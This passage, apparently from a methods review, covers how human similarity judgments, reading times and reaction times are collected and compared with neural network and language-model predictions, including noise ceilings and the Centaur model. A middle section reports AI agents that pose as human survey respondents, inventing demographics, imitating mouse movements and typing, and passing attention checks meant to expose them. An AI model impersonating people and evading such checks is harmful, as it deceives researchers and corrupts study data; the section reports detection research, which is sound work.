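These rules removed 818,240 choices, or 14.83%, and left 4,699,160 from 12,340 workers. The team had planned for a loss of 10%. The loss was 8.65% in the first part of the collection, which Zheng and colleagues described, so it must have been around 17% in the later parts. Some of that rise may come from changes to the rules, which the team partly revised during collection to balance data quality against data loss.

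The rules catch only persistent offenders. Someone who clicked at random through four assignments and left would pass the speed rule, and their 80 trials would be too few for the repetition rule to apply. Missing such workers probably does little harm to a dataset of this size, but a study with a few hundred workers would need stricter rules.

Each object appeared in only one photograph. The THINGS brain recordings used 12 photographs per object, so comparing the judgments with the recordings assumes that the judged photograph is typical of its object.

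### From choices to an embedding

The 4.7 million choices cover less than half a percent of the possible triplets. To estimate the rest, Hebart and colleagues used a method from Zheng and colleagues that fits an embedding, a list of non-negative numbers for each object. Each number represents how strongly the object has some property. The method infers the properties from the choices alone.

The similarity of objects i and j is the dot product of their lists. This means multiplying the two objects' values on each dimension and adding up the results:

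Sᵢⱼ = Σ_f xᵢ_f · xⱼ_f

A softmax function then turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability that a person groups i with j and rejects k is:

P = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

Suppose the model has two dimensions, "animal" and "household", with these invented values: dog (2, 0.5), cat (2, 1), hammer (0, 1) and wolf (2, 0). The similarity of dog and cat is 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. When the third object is the hammer, whose similarities to the dog and the cat are 0.5 and 1, the model predicts that 95% of people will pair the dog with the cat. When the third object is the wolf, whose similarity to each is 4, the prediction falls to 45%. The objects' values are the same in both cases, so a fixed embedding can account for at least some effects of context.

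The fitting procedure adjusts all the values to make this quantity as small as possible:

−Σ log P(chosen pair) + λ Σ |x|

The first term is large when the model gives a low probability to the pairs people actually chose. The second is a sparsity penalty. It uses absolute values, whereas the ridge penalty uses squares, so it drives many values to zero and leaves each object with a few interpretable properties. Hebart and colleagues fitted on 90% of the choices, kept 10% for testing, and set λ by cross-validation within the fitting data. They started with 90 random dimensions and removed every dimension on which no object reached 0.1. Because the result depends slightly on the random start, they ran the procedure 72 times and kept the embedding whose dimensions recurred most reliably in the other runs. It had 66 dimensions. One of the researchers named them by eye, so labels such as "plant-related"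 are interpretations.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether such an embedding can predict the similarity of two objects that never appeared together in the triplets used to fit it. They chose 48 objects, collected answers to all 17,296 triplets among them, and refitted the embedding without any triplet that contained two of the 48. The predicted similarities correlated with the measured ones at 0.90. This is strong evidence that a small sample of triplets is enough to capture broad distinctions between objects.

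The method also works for other stimuli. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applied it to 1.8 million judgments of 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions. That comes to about 30 judgments per pair of photographs, compared with 8 in THINGS.

A neural network can do the task too. For each triplet, the researcher finds the two images with the most similar activations and counts how often people chose the same pair. Representational similarity analysis can instead use a full matrix calculated from the embedding, but that matrix is the output of a fitted model and obscures disagreements between people.

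### What the judgments cost

Workers received $0.10 for 20 trials, so their pay for the whole collection came to about $27,600 before platform fees, including about $4,100 for choices the team later threw away. The total is less than half the estimated scanner bill for the three people in the main THINGS fMRI recordings. Asking about every triplet once at the same rate would have cost $5.3 million.

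Collecting the data was inexpensive partly because workers earned low pay. The median response took 2.85 seconds, so with the half-second pause an assignment lasted about 67 seconds and paid roughly $5.40 an hour. Average hourly pay was probably lower, because a few slow responses pull the mean response time above the median and workers also spent time on a form about themselves. At the median pace, the collection took about 5,100 hours of work. Paying $12 an hour would have raised the cost to about $62,000.

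Small studies remain cheap at any reasonable wage. At the THINGS pace, 3,600 judgments would take less than three and a half hours of total work and cost about $40 at $12 an hour.

Large sets of triplet choices soon reach diminishing returns. An embedding fitted to the first 1.46 million choices had 49 dimensions and predicted 64.6% of held-out choices. With 4.70 million choices, it had 66 dimensions and predicted 64.1%, so the extra data cost about $20,000 in pay without improving accuracy on random triplets. The larger embedding did capture finer detail. Hebart and colleagues compared both embeddings with eight existing sets of ratings within categories such as animals or furniture, and the larger one did better on seven of them, with an average gain of 0.04 in correlation. They advise against collecting more of the same data and suggest studying differences between people or similarity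 within categories.

### How good is 64%?

Guessing gives 33.3%, so 64.1% is well above chance, and it is close to the rate at which people agree with each other. Hebart and colleagues measured this agreement by having many people judge each triplet in sets of 1,000. On average, 68.7% of people chose the most popular answer to a triplet in one of the new sets, and 67.7% did in the other. Individuals were 86.3% consistent with themselves on the repeated triplets mentioned earlier.

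The distance from chance gives a fairer picture than the raw percentages:

- Against agreement between people: (64.1 − 33.3) / (68.7 − 33.3) = 87%, or 90% with the lower figure of 67.7.
- Against consistency within a person: (64.1 − 33.3) / (86.3 − 33.3) = 58%.

The embedding thus captures most of what people's choices have in common and much less of how an individual chooses. Because it makes the same prediction for everyone, it can't capture the differences between people, even though each person is fairly consistent. The same limit applies to a network scored against pooled choices, so a score of "90% of the noise ceiling" measures the network's fit to a shared tendency.

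Even the lower limit is higher than the rate at which two people agree. If 68%, 20% and 12% of people chose the three options in a triplet, two people picked at random would agree only 52% of the time. A network that predicts 60% of choices could do better than another person would and still miss part of the pattern people share.

Both limits are somewhat too high. The figure for agreement between people counts whichever answer happened to be most popular in the sample. If people had no preference among three objects, the most popular one would still get an average of about 41% of 40 answers by luck, instead of 33%. The effect is smaller for triplets with a clear favourite. The figure for consistency within a person is too high because the repeat came only about a minute later at the median pace, so some people probably remembered their first answer. Repeating the triplets on another day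 would remove most of this effect, but it requires finding the same workers again.

### AI-generated answers in online studies

Researchers use recruitment platforms for the promise of fast access to real people, as Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) note in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*. Language models have made it harder for platforms to provide this. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who ask a chatbot for help, AI agents that complete a study after a person gives them the link, and agents that hold their own accounts on a platform and work without supervision. Evidence that one of these is happening is only weak evidence that the others are.

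Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent around OpenAI's o4-mini to take online surveys. He gave it an invented age, education and income for each survey. It kept track of its earlier answers, paused for a plausible reading time, moved the mouse and typed with occasional errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions that anyone reading properly should get right. One question instructed humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent always typed 17. Westwood tested it on surveys, not similarity tasks, but it could convert images into written descriptions, so photographs would not be much of an obstacle. Models have also improved considerably since then.

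Reaction-time experiments may be vulnerable to bots too. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suggested that odd patterns in response times pointed to bots in one of their datasets from Prolific, a large recruitment platform. Chetverikov (2026) replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual response times do not imply bots. The original group accepted this criticism in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but showed videos of bots, made with prompts alone, completing three typical online experiments.

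This evidence doesn't show how many AI agents take part, and the two largest attempts to count them disagree. Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Their check flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and 1% or less on every other platform. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests on seven platforms and found failure rates from 6% to 41%, compared with 2.4% among people tested in person. The second range may overestimate the share of agents, because careless people at home could fail such tests more often than people in a laboratory.

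The first estimate has its own problems. Prolific funded the study, employs Gordon and supplied the detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports Westwood's objection that outside researchers can't examine the tool, and also that the study used participants with high approval ratings. Still, the flagged answers on MTurk were poor, whereas the chatbots the team ran for comparison did better than humans on nearly every measure. The flagged respondents were therefore probably scripted bots, which MTurk has had for years.

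Careless and dishonest people are probably still a larger problem than AI agents or chatbot help. Gordon and colleagues found that differences in human data quality between types of platform mattered several times more than either. Panels that recruit their own participants gave the best data and were the cheapest per usable response. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes human respondents who barely speak English and whose data look like a bot's, as well as a trade in MTurk worker accounts.

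### Which checks still work

Attention checks still catch careless people, but passing them no longer shows that a respondent is human, and neither do good, consistent answers. Checks on how answers are submitted are more promising. Prolific's tool, for example, tests the software environment in which someone takes the study. According to Retraction Watch, it caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. With so few human surveys, the true false-alarm rate could still be over 2%. The AI surveys came from only five agents, so the result is weak evidence that the tool would catch an agent designed to avoid detection.

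CloudResearch, another recruitment company, claims that mouse movements and timing identify AI respondents with 100% accuracy "under current conditions", and is sponsoring a $50,000 contest to build an agent that escapes detection. This accuracy may not last, since Westwood's program already imitated mouse movements. *A Crisis of Unverifiable Data* documents irregularities on Prolific and recommends that researchers analyse IP addresses themselves instead of trusting the platform. The WU Vienna *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends designing tasks that make AI use difficult or unattractive. The odd-one-out task does this to some extent, because clicking takes three seconds and pasting three pictures into a chatbot takes longer, but it doesn't discourage someone running an automated agent.

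Chatbots are very unlikely to have influenced the THINGS judgments, because Hebart and colleagues submitted their paper in August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT was released. Scripted bots and random clicking were possible, and the exclusion rules addressed those.

In newer data, contamination by AI agents can make a model look more human-like than it is. Suppose a network agrees with 60% of human choices and 90% of an AI agent's choices. If 16% of the "human" data come from such agents, the network's score rises to 65%, whereas the same share of random clicking would lower it to 56%. The problem may not show up in the noise ceiling, because agents that answer alike can also raise the apparent agreement between people.

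A study that collects judgments now should therefore report the platform, the dates and the checks it used. It should also give a few hundred of the same triplets to people in a supervised room. If their answers differ from the online answers by more than chance would explain, the online data need further scrutiny before anyone uses them to call a model human-like.

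## Collecting reaction times and reading times

Researchers can collect reaction times, like similarity judgments, from people at home using a web browser. Reaction times are harder to compare with a model because researchers must first assume how something the network computes translates into a time.

### Recording the response

In a laboratory, a computer measures the time between the stimulus appearing and the person pressing a key. A typical screen redraws 60 times a second, so a picture can appear up to 17 milliseconds (ms) after the program calls for it. Keyboards also add delays. A light sensor on the screen can measure the screen delay, and a purpose-built button box largely avoids the keyboard delay.

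In online studies, the participant's own computer or phone records the reaction times. A constant delay matters little if the study compares two conditions within the same person, because subtracting one condition's times from the other's removes it. A delay that varies from trial to trial adds noise, but usually not much. If someone's reaction times have a standard deviation of 100 ms and the equipment adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 10 ms, the total is √(100² + 10²), or about 100.5 ms. Equipment matters more when a study compares people with each other, because a laptop's delay can be mistaken for a slow response. Researchers also can't see whether an online participant is distracted or is an AI agent.

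### Outliers, speed and accuracy

A response after 50 ms probably means the person pressed the key too early, and one after 20 seconds probably means they looked away. Researchers usually discard responses outside fixed limits, but they disagree about the limits. *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) collected word-by-word reading times from 2,000 people and dropped times above 7,000 ms at the words of interest, which removed less than 0.03% of them. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) uses part of the same data but keeps only times from 100 to 5,000 ms. Its upper limit is 3,000 ms for a second dataset, in which 181 people read stories.

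A strict limit on reading times can remove slow responses caused by real difficulty as well as those caused by distraction. Suppose people normally spend 400 ms on a word, but a hard sentence makes 2% of them spend 4,000 ms. Those responses raise the average by 72 ms, and a 3,000 ms limit would erase this effect. It is therefore safer to fix the limit before comparing any model with the data. Huang and colleagues set theirs using data from the first 150 participants.

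Taking the logarithm of each time also reduces the influence of slow responses. *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026), a dataset on hard sentences, uses log times in its regressions. Huang and colleagues used raw times for their main analysis because a log scale assumes that a word's unpredictability multiplies reading time instead of adding to it. When they repeated the analysis with logs, the effects were much smaller but the conclusions were the same.

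The diffusion model shows how much a person's caution can change reaction times. Let v be the average rate at which evidence builds up, and a the distance between the thresholds for the two possible answers. If the evidence starts midway and its noise has a standard size of 1, then:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−va))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × (1 − e^(−va)) / (1 + e^(−va))

| | Evidence rate v | Threshold distance a | Accuracy | Decision time |
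|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty person | 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.19 s |
| Careful person | 2 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 s |
| Careful person, harder picture | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 s |

The first two people see equally well, but the more careful one takes 0.29 seconds longer. Comparing only times would make this look like a difference in difficulty. Researchers can fit the diffusion model to separate caution from the quality of the evidence, or at least give everyone the same instructions and report accuracy alongside the times. Analysing only correct responses does not solve the problem, because the careful person's correct responses are slower too.

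Reading studies use comprehension questions to measure accuracy. Huang and colleagues excluded participants who correctly answered fewer than 80% of the questions about ordinary sentences. For one type of hard sentence, only 37% of answers to questions about the ambiguity were correct, so many of the reading times came from people who moved on without reaching the correct interpretation.

### A time for every word

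In self-paced reading, a sentence first appears as a row of dashes. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes how each press of the space bar reveals the next word and hides the previous one. The time between presses is the word's reading time. The method needs only a browser, but people can't look back at earlier words. They also press the bar before they have fully understood a word, so the slowdown from a difficult word often appears on the next one, which researchers call spillover. In most of the sentence types that Huang and colleagues tested, the slowdown was largest one word after the difficult word.

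Eye-tracking lets people read normally while a camera records where they look. The eyes rest on a word (a fixation), then jump forwards or backwards. For example, a reader might look at "remained" for 250 ms, jump back to "fed" for 300 ms, look at "lamb" for 200 ms, return to "remained" for 150 ms and move on. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated several reading times for each word from this kind of record.

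- The first visit to "remained" lasted 250 ms. Timkey and colleagues call this regressive gaze duration, because the reader then jumped backwards. Had the eyes moved on to the next word, the same 250 ms would have counted as forward reading time.
- The regressive go-past time is everything until the reader gets past the word: 250 + 300 + 200 + 150 = 900 ms.
- The backward jump also counts towards the share of readers who went back.

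If a paper reports "reading time" without naming the measure, the value here could be 250 or 900 ms, and a model may fit one but not the other.

### Giving a model a reaction time

A linking assumption specifies how an internal or output quantity of a model corresponds to a human reaction or reading time. For language models, the usual quantity is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a word in its context. Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, so a word with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a word with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

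Researchers convert surprisal from bits to milliseconds by fitting a regression of human reading times on surprisal, word length, word frequency and position in the sentence. The regression also includes the surprisal of earlier words to allow for spillover. Huang and colleagues fitted theirs to reading times for ordinary sentences, using surprisal from the language model GPT-2, and found that each bit added 1.12 ms to the reading time of the word itself and 1.12 ms to that of the next word.

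Their sentence "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" shows how the link works. Most readers take "fed" as the main verb and run into trouble at "remained". In the control version, "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm", there is no such trap. Suppose a model gives "remained" a probability of 1/1,024 in the first version and 1/4 in the second:

1. The difference in surprisal is 10 − 2 = 8 bits.
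2. The predicted slowdown is 8 × 1.12 ≈ 9 ms on "remained", and the same again on "relatively".
3. People actually slowed down by 202 ms on the word after "remained", averaged over sentences of this type.
4. To predict 202 ms, the difference would have to be 202 / 1.12 ≈ 180 bits, which means making the word about 10⁵⁴ times less likely.

Researchers can count steps to get a reaction time from a recurrent network that classifies pictures. The network passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, and its answer can change from one step to the next. They pick a stopping rule, such as the first step at which one answer reaches 90% probability, and treat the number of steps as the network's reaction time. If a clear photograph takes three steps and a cluttered one takes seven, people should also be slower on the cluttered one. The score can depend on the stopping rule as well as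 the network, because a threshold of 99% might put the pictures in a different order.

Researchers can also feed the network's output into a diffusion model as the rate of evidence. Many networks always give the same output for the same picture, so the researcher has to add the noise. This method predicts errors as well as times. In the table above, halving the evidence rate makes the careful person 0.28 seconds slower and lowers accuracy from 98% to 88%. If people slow down on a hard picture without making more errors, the prediction fails, unless they also became more cautious.

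A test of any of these predictions is a test of the model and the link together. When it fails, either could be wrong.

### Hard sentences: the SAP Benchmark

Huang and colleagues collected the reading times that make up the Syntactic Ambiguity Processing (SAP) Benchmark from participants recruited through Prolific. Each participant read 40 ordinary sentences and 52 from 13 experimental conditions. Nobody saw more than four sentences from one condition, because people get used to a strange construction and speed up. Between 220 and 440 people read each hard sentence, enough to measure sentences individually. A session took about 25 minutes and paid roughly $12 an hour, so pay for 2,000 people comes to about $10,000 before platform fees and replacements for excluded participants. That is a sixth of the estimated cost of scanner time for the main THINGS fMRI recordings.

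Sentences of the "fed the lamb" type slowed people by 202 ms, but GPT-2's surprisal predicted a slowdown of 7 ms. Two other types of misleading sentence slowed people by 150 and 64 ms, while the model predicted about the same difficulty for all three. Within each type, some sentences were consistently harder than others, and the split-half reliability of these differences was above 0.8. Surprisal explained little more than half of this repeatable variation at best.

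The predictions were much closer to the data on the ordinary sentences, but a regression with only word length, frequency and position did about as well as one that included surprisal. A good fit on everyday text is therefore weak evidence that a language model is human-like. To address this, *STRUCTURALCOST* adds surprisal to a regression that already contains simple word properties and tests whether the fit improves.

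Huang and colleagues say the failure could mean that people's predictions differ from the model's, or that prediction explains less of reading than many researchers assume. Timkey and colleagues tested this further by tracking the eyes of 368 people as they read the SAP sentences, and computing surprisal in 409 ways from many language models. When readers moved straight on, the three misleading types slowed them by an average of 17 ms at the critical word, and GPT-2 predicted 12 ms. When readers went back, the go-past time on the following word rose by 584 ms, but no model family predicted more than 29 ms.

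A steeper curve relating surprisal to time would not solve this. Timkey and colleagues compared words with the same GPT-2 surprisal, between 12 and 15 bits. The average go-past time was about 800 ms in ordinary sentences and about 1,840 ms in misleading ones, so no single curve can fit both averages. They also varied the number of sentence structures that one family of models could consider at once, from 1 to 1,000, but limiting this number did not help.

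This evidence counts more against the link than against any particular model, because surprisal works for forward reading and many different models fail on rereading in the same way. Readers who notice a mistake probably do extra repair work that a word's probability doesn't measure. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* adds evidence against the link by keeping GPT-2 and replacing only the link. It finds that how the model's internal states develop from word to word predicts human difficulty beyond what surprisal does.

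However, *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) starts from three sizes of GPT-2 and shows that a neural language model's surprisal can account for the slowdowns. So the SAP results alone don't rule out surprisal as a link. They show that it fails for models trained in the usual way, and training on ordinary text may never produce a model for which it works.

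### Larger models fit reading times worse

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested five models from the GPT-Neo family and eight from the OPT family on two datasets of human reading. Within each family, the better a model predicted the next word, the worse its surprisal fitted the reading times, without exception. Early studies had found that better language models also predicted reading times better.

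The reading times predicted from larger models were too short for names and too long for function words such as "might" or "and". Oh and Schuler suggest that larger models memorise sequences from their training text. If a politician's full name appears thousands of times in that text, the model might give the surname a probability of 0.9, which is a surprisal of 0.15 bits. For a reader who has never heard of the politician, the surprisal could easily be 10 bits.

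How well a model predicts reading times also depends on how much it has been trained. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied model size and training data separately and found that most models predicted reading times best after training on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words). With more training, their predictions of reading times got worse even though they kept getting better at predicting text. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) offers a related explanation, that reading times depend mostly on simple statistics of short word sequences, while large models learn more complicated ones.

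The finding still stood in October 2026. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) extends the work to Chinese and reviews the evidence. It notes that the effect persists when researchers remove the test passages from the training data, so leakage is not the cause. Timkey and colleagues found the same trend on hard sentences, where larger models predicted smaller slowdowns.

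In at least one exception, *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) found that GPT-2 Medium consistently beat the smaller GPT-2 Small on OneStop, a 2025 reading dataset with an especially large number of participants. This comparison between two old models doesn't overturn the trend, but it suggests that the best size depends on the text and the readers. A claim that one model reads more like a human than another should hold on several reading datasets.

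### Psych-101 and Centaur

Psych-101 is the broadest collection of human behaviour that researchers have used to train a model. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created it for *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* by rewriting 160 published experiments as text, with 10.7 million choices from 60,092 people. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the person had done so far, and called the result Centaur.

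Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the average negative log of the probability it gave to people's choices, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and specialised models from cognitive science 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the human choice. Centaur also beat the original Llama on experiments it had not seen in training, including one on logical reasoning.

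The Centaur study also had nearly four million response times. It related these to the models' predictions through Hick's law, which holds that people take longer when their choice is more uncertain. Entropy measures this uncertainty. A 50/50 choice between two options has 1 bit of entropy, and a 90/10 choice has 0.47. A regression on Centaur's entropies explained 87% of the variance in log response times, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the cognitive models'. These percentages include variance explained by the regression's adjustments for groups in the data, such as slower and faster people. Most of the 87% may therefore have little to do with Centaur, and the gap of 10 to 12 percentage points is the better guide to what it adds.

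The paper reports a human ceiling for only two of the experiments, and only for choices, not response times. Centaur scored well above it, which should be impossible for a true ceiling. This happened because Centaur's input included each person's earlier choices, while this kind of ceiling assumes that each response depends only on the current question. When Binz and colleagues gave Centaur one question at a time, it reached about half the ceiling and did no better than the cognitive models.

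Critics found the same dependence on earlier choices. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, report that Centaur beats the specialised models even without a description of the task, but falls behind on some tasks when the choice history is removed. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks on which Centaur did especially well with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur did not switch to "J", and it still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. When given only the sequence of chosen letters, it beat them on two.

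People do repeat and alternate their choices, so a model that uses these patterns is capturing a real feature of behaviour. Centaur also predicted worse in all of Liu and Ding's altered conditions than with the original text, so it was using some information about the task. In three experiments, Binz and colleagues ran Centaur without human choices to continue from. On a gambling task it earned 54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for people. Still, accurate prediction of the next choice is poor evidence that Centaur approaches the task as a person does.

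Centaur looked less human-like in tests outside its training data. Science (2025) reported criticism that it remembers far too many digits and responds at superhuman speed. An ArnoldIT blog post (2025) quotes figures from press coverage of up to 256 digits, where people manage about seven, and reaction times of 1 ms when prompted. The reaction times are weaker evidence against Centaur than they seem, because asking the model to write a time is a different way of linking it to human reaction times from using the entropy of its choices. The digit span is harder to dismiss. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur behaves this way because it has none of the basic limits of human cognition, and that predicting people would not explain them anyway. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not.

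Both sides value the Psych-101 dataset. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on it, and they predicted the choices it records better than models trained on other behavioural data. Anyone who tests such a model should check what was in its training data, since Psych-101 includes the THINGS odd-one-out task. The dataset leaves out experiments that don't translate well into text, including much of the research on perception.

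### Strong effects, unreliable individuals

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word and are slower when the word spells a different colour. Almost any group of people shows the effect. Yet if the same people come back another day, those with the largest effect the first time often don't have the largest effect the second time. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, showed that many well-established tasks behave like this. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people:

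reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

Suppose the average Stroop effect is 60 ms and people's true effects have a standard deviation of 15 ms (a variance of 225). Each person does 50 trials per condition, and their reaction times within a condition have a standard deviation of 150 ms. The error variance of each condition's average is 150² / 50 = 450, and subtracting one average from the other to get the person's effect doubles it to 900. Reliability is 225 / (225 + 900) = 0.20. With 30 people, the average effect would still be almost ten standard errors above zero. Quadrupling the trials to 200 per condition would raise reliability only to 0.50.

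*Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* explains that the tasks that became popular may be the ones on which people differ least, because a small spread between people makes an average effect easier to detect. Better task design can make individual scores more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* used tasks that made people process the conflicting information more fully, and obtained reliable individual scores in under 100 trials per task.

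Low reliability in measuring individual people's effects matters little for a model that is supposed to match the average person, as long as the differences between stimuli are repeatable, as they were for the misleading SAP sentences. It is a serious problem for a claim that a model reproduces individual people. With a reliability of 0.20, even a perfect copy of each person's true effect would correlate with the measured effects at only √0.20, or about 0.45.

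To estimate reliability from one session, researchers split each person's trials into two halves, correlate the halves across people, and correct for the smaller number of trials. The result of a single split depends on which trials happen to fall in each half, and comparing the first half of the session with the second confuses noise with practice or fatigue. *Methods to split cognitive task data for estimating split-half reliability* (2022) recommends drawing many random splits instead. Kahveci, Bathke and Blechert (2024), in *Reaction-time task reliability is more accurately computed with permutation-based split-half correlations*, calculated that a stable estimate took about 5,400 splits for 30 people with 256 trials each. This figure is for an especially noisy kind of score, a difference between two differences of median reaction times.

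If the results of single splits have a standard deviation of 0.10, averaging 15 of them leaves an uncertainty of about 0.026, and averaging 5,400 leaves about 0.001. Extra splits take only computing time, but they reduce only the uncertainty from splitting the data at random, not the uncertainty from having tested just 30 people.

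## Estimating the noise ceiling

Split-half reliability shows whether reaction times are repeatable, and it is also one of several ways to estimate a noise ceiling. These methods all compare recordings of the same stimulus, but they don't all estimate the same quantity, and using the wrong formula can make a mediocre model look nearly perfect.

### The ceiling for averaged responses

Suppose a person sees each of a set of pictures several times, and consider one voxel. Let S be the variance of its signal across pictures, N the variance of its noise between showings, and n the number of showings per picture. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) defines the ceiling as the highest correlation that any prediction made from the picture alone could reach. The derivation takes four steps:

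1. Averaging over n showings leaves the signal as it is and divides the noise variance by n, so the averaged responses have a variance of S + N/n.
2. Nothing in the picture predicts the noise, so the best possible prediction is the signal itself.
3. The covariance between the signal and the averaged responses is S, because the noise is unrelated to the signal.
4. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives S / √(S × (S + N/n)).

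This simplifies to:

ceiling = √(S / (S + N/n))

With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, the formula gives these values:

| Showings averaged | Variance of the average | Share due to signal | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 20% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 43% | 0.65 |
| 12 | 1.33 | 75% | 0.87 |

The share due to signal is the reliability of the averaged responses, and the ceiling is its square root.

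The ceiling depends on how many showings are averaged, even for the same voxel and person. A model's correlation of 0.40 is 89% of the ceiling for single showings but 46% for averages of twelve.

The formula accounts only for noise in the test data. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, point out that it assumes unlimited data for fitting the encoding model. In practice, researchers fit the weights on a limited number of noisy responses, with a ridge penalty that shrinks the weights. Even a network with exactly the right features would therefore score below the ceiling, so part of the remaining gap comes from fitting the weights.

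### Estimating the ceiling from repeated showings

Researchers can't observe S and N separately, but they can work them out from the variance across trials:

1. For each picture, calculate the variance of the responses between its showings. The average over all pictures estimates N.
2. Average the showings of each picture, and calculate the variance of these averages across pictures. This estimates S + N/n.
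3. Subtract N/n to get S, and put the results into the formula.

In the example with three showings, the variance between showings is about 4 and the variance of the averages is about 2.33. Subtracting 4/3 from 2.33 leaves a signal variance of 1, and the ceiling is 0.65.

The subtraction is necessary because an average over a few showings still contains noise. Kay, Prince and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling*, show that such averages can appear to have structure even when the simulated voxels carry no signal. They also warn against using the wrong divisor when calculating the noise variance. For three showings, dividing by 3 instead of 2 would lower the noise variance from 4 to 2.67 and raise the ceiling from 0.65 to 0.79.

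Maier and colleagues, who compare the common estimators in a November 2026 paper, add that each trial needs centring before the noise ceiling is estimated. Otherwise, if a voxel's signal is higher for every picture in one session, that shift counts as noise, although it has no effect on a correlation.

The split-half method reaches the same quantity by another route:

1. Randomly divide each picture's showings into two halves, and average within each half.
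2. Correlate the two sets of averages across pictures to get r.
3. Correct r with the Spearman-Brown formula, R = 2r / (1 + r). Each half has only half the showings, so r understates the reliability of the full average.
4. Take the square root of R.

With twelve showings, each half averages six, so r should be 1 / (1 + 4/6) = 0.60. The correction gives 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75, and the square root is 0.87, as in the table.

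As with reaction times, researchers average over many random splits. Maier and colleagues recommend averaging the corrected values first, then setting the average to zero if it is negative, and then taking the square root. Suppose a voxel has no signal, and two splits give correlations of 0.2 and −0.2. The corrected values are 0.33 and −0.50. Their average is negative, so the ceiling is correctly set to zero. Setting the negative value to zero first and then averaging the square roots would give a ceiling of 0.29.

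*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* takes the square root before averaging, but warns that its estimator behaves badly when the halves barely correlate. The author's former laboratory used it for recordings of neurons with hundreds of images and about 50 repeats of each, where taking the square root before or after averaging probably makes little difference. Most fMRI datasets have far fewer repeats.

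The two methods usually agree. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues found that they gave similar estimates in simulations, and Maier and colleagues found that they gave nearly identical estimates on real recordings. The variance method is the safer default because it needs no random splits and works with an odd number of showings. In the Natural Scenes Dataset and CNeuroMod-THINGS, for example, participants saw most pictures three times, which can't be split into equal halves.

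### Mistaking reliability for the ceiling

Corrected split-half reliability is the largest share of variance a perfect model could explain, as *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart, 2025) explains. Because it looks like a correlation, many researchers treat it as the highest correlation a model could reach, but that limit is its square root. Noise in both halves of the data lowers the correlation between them, whereas a perfect model's predictions contain no noise, so only the noise in the data lowers their correlation with it.

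With three showings, the voxel has a reliability of 0.43 and a ceiling of 0.65. A model's predictions might correlate with its averaged responses at 0.40.

- Dividing by the reliability, 0.40 / 0.43, gives 93%. This is the mistake.
- Dividing by the ceiling, 0.40 / 0.65, gives 61% of the highest possible correlation.
- Squaring the score first, 0.40² / 0.43, gives 37% of the explainable variance.

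*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) uses the last formula for a different problem, predicting which questions a language model will learn to answer. The figures of 61% and 37% both correctly describe the same result, so a paper has to state which one it reports. A score that is already a share of variance must be divided by the ceiling without the square root. Dividing 0.16 by 0.65, which includes the square root, would give 24% and make the model look worse than it is.

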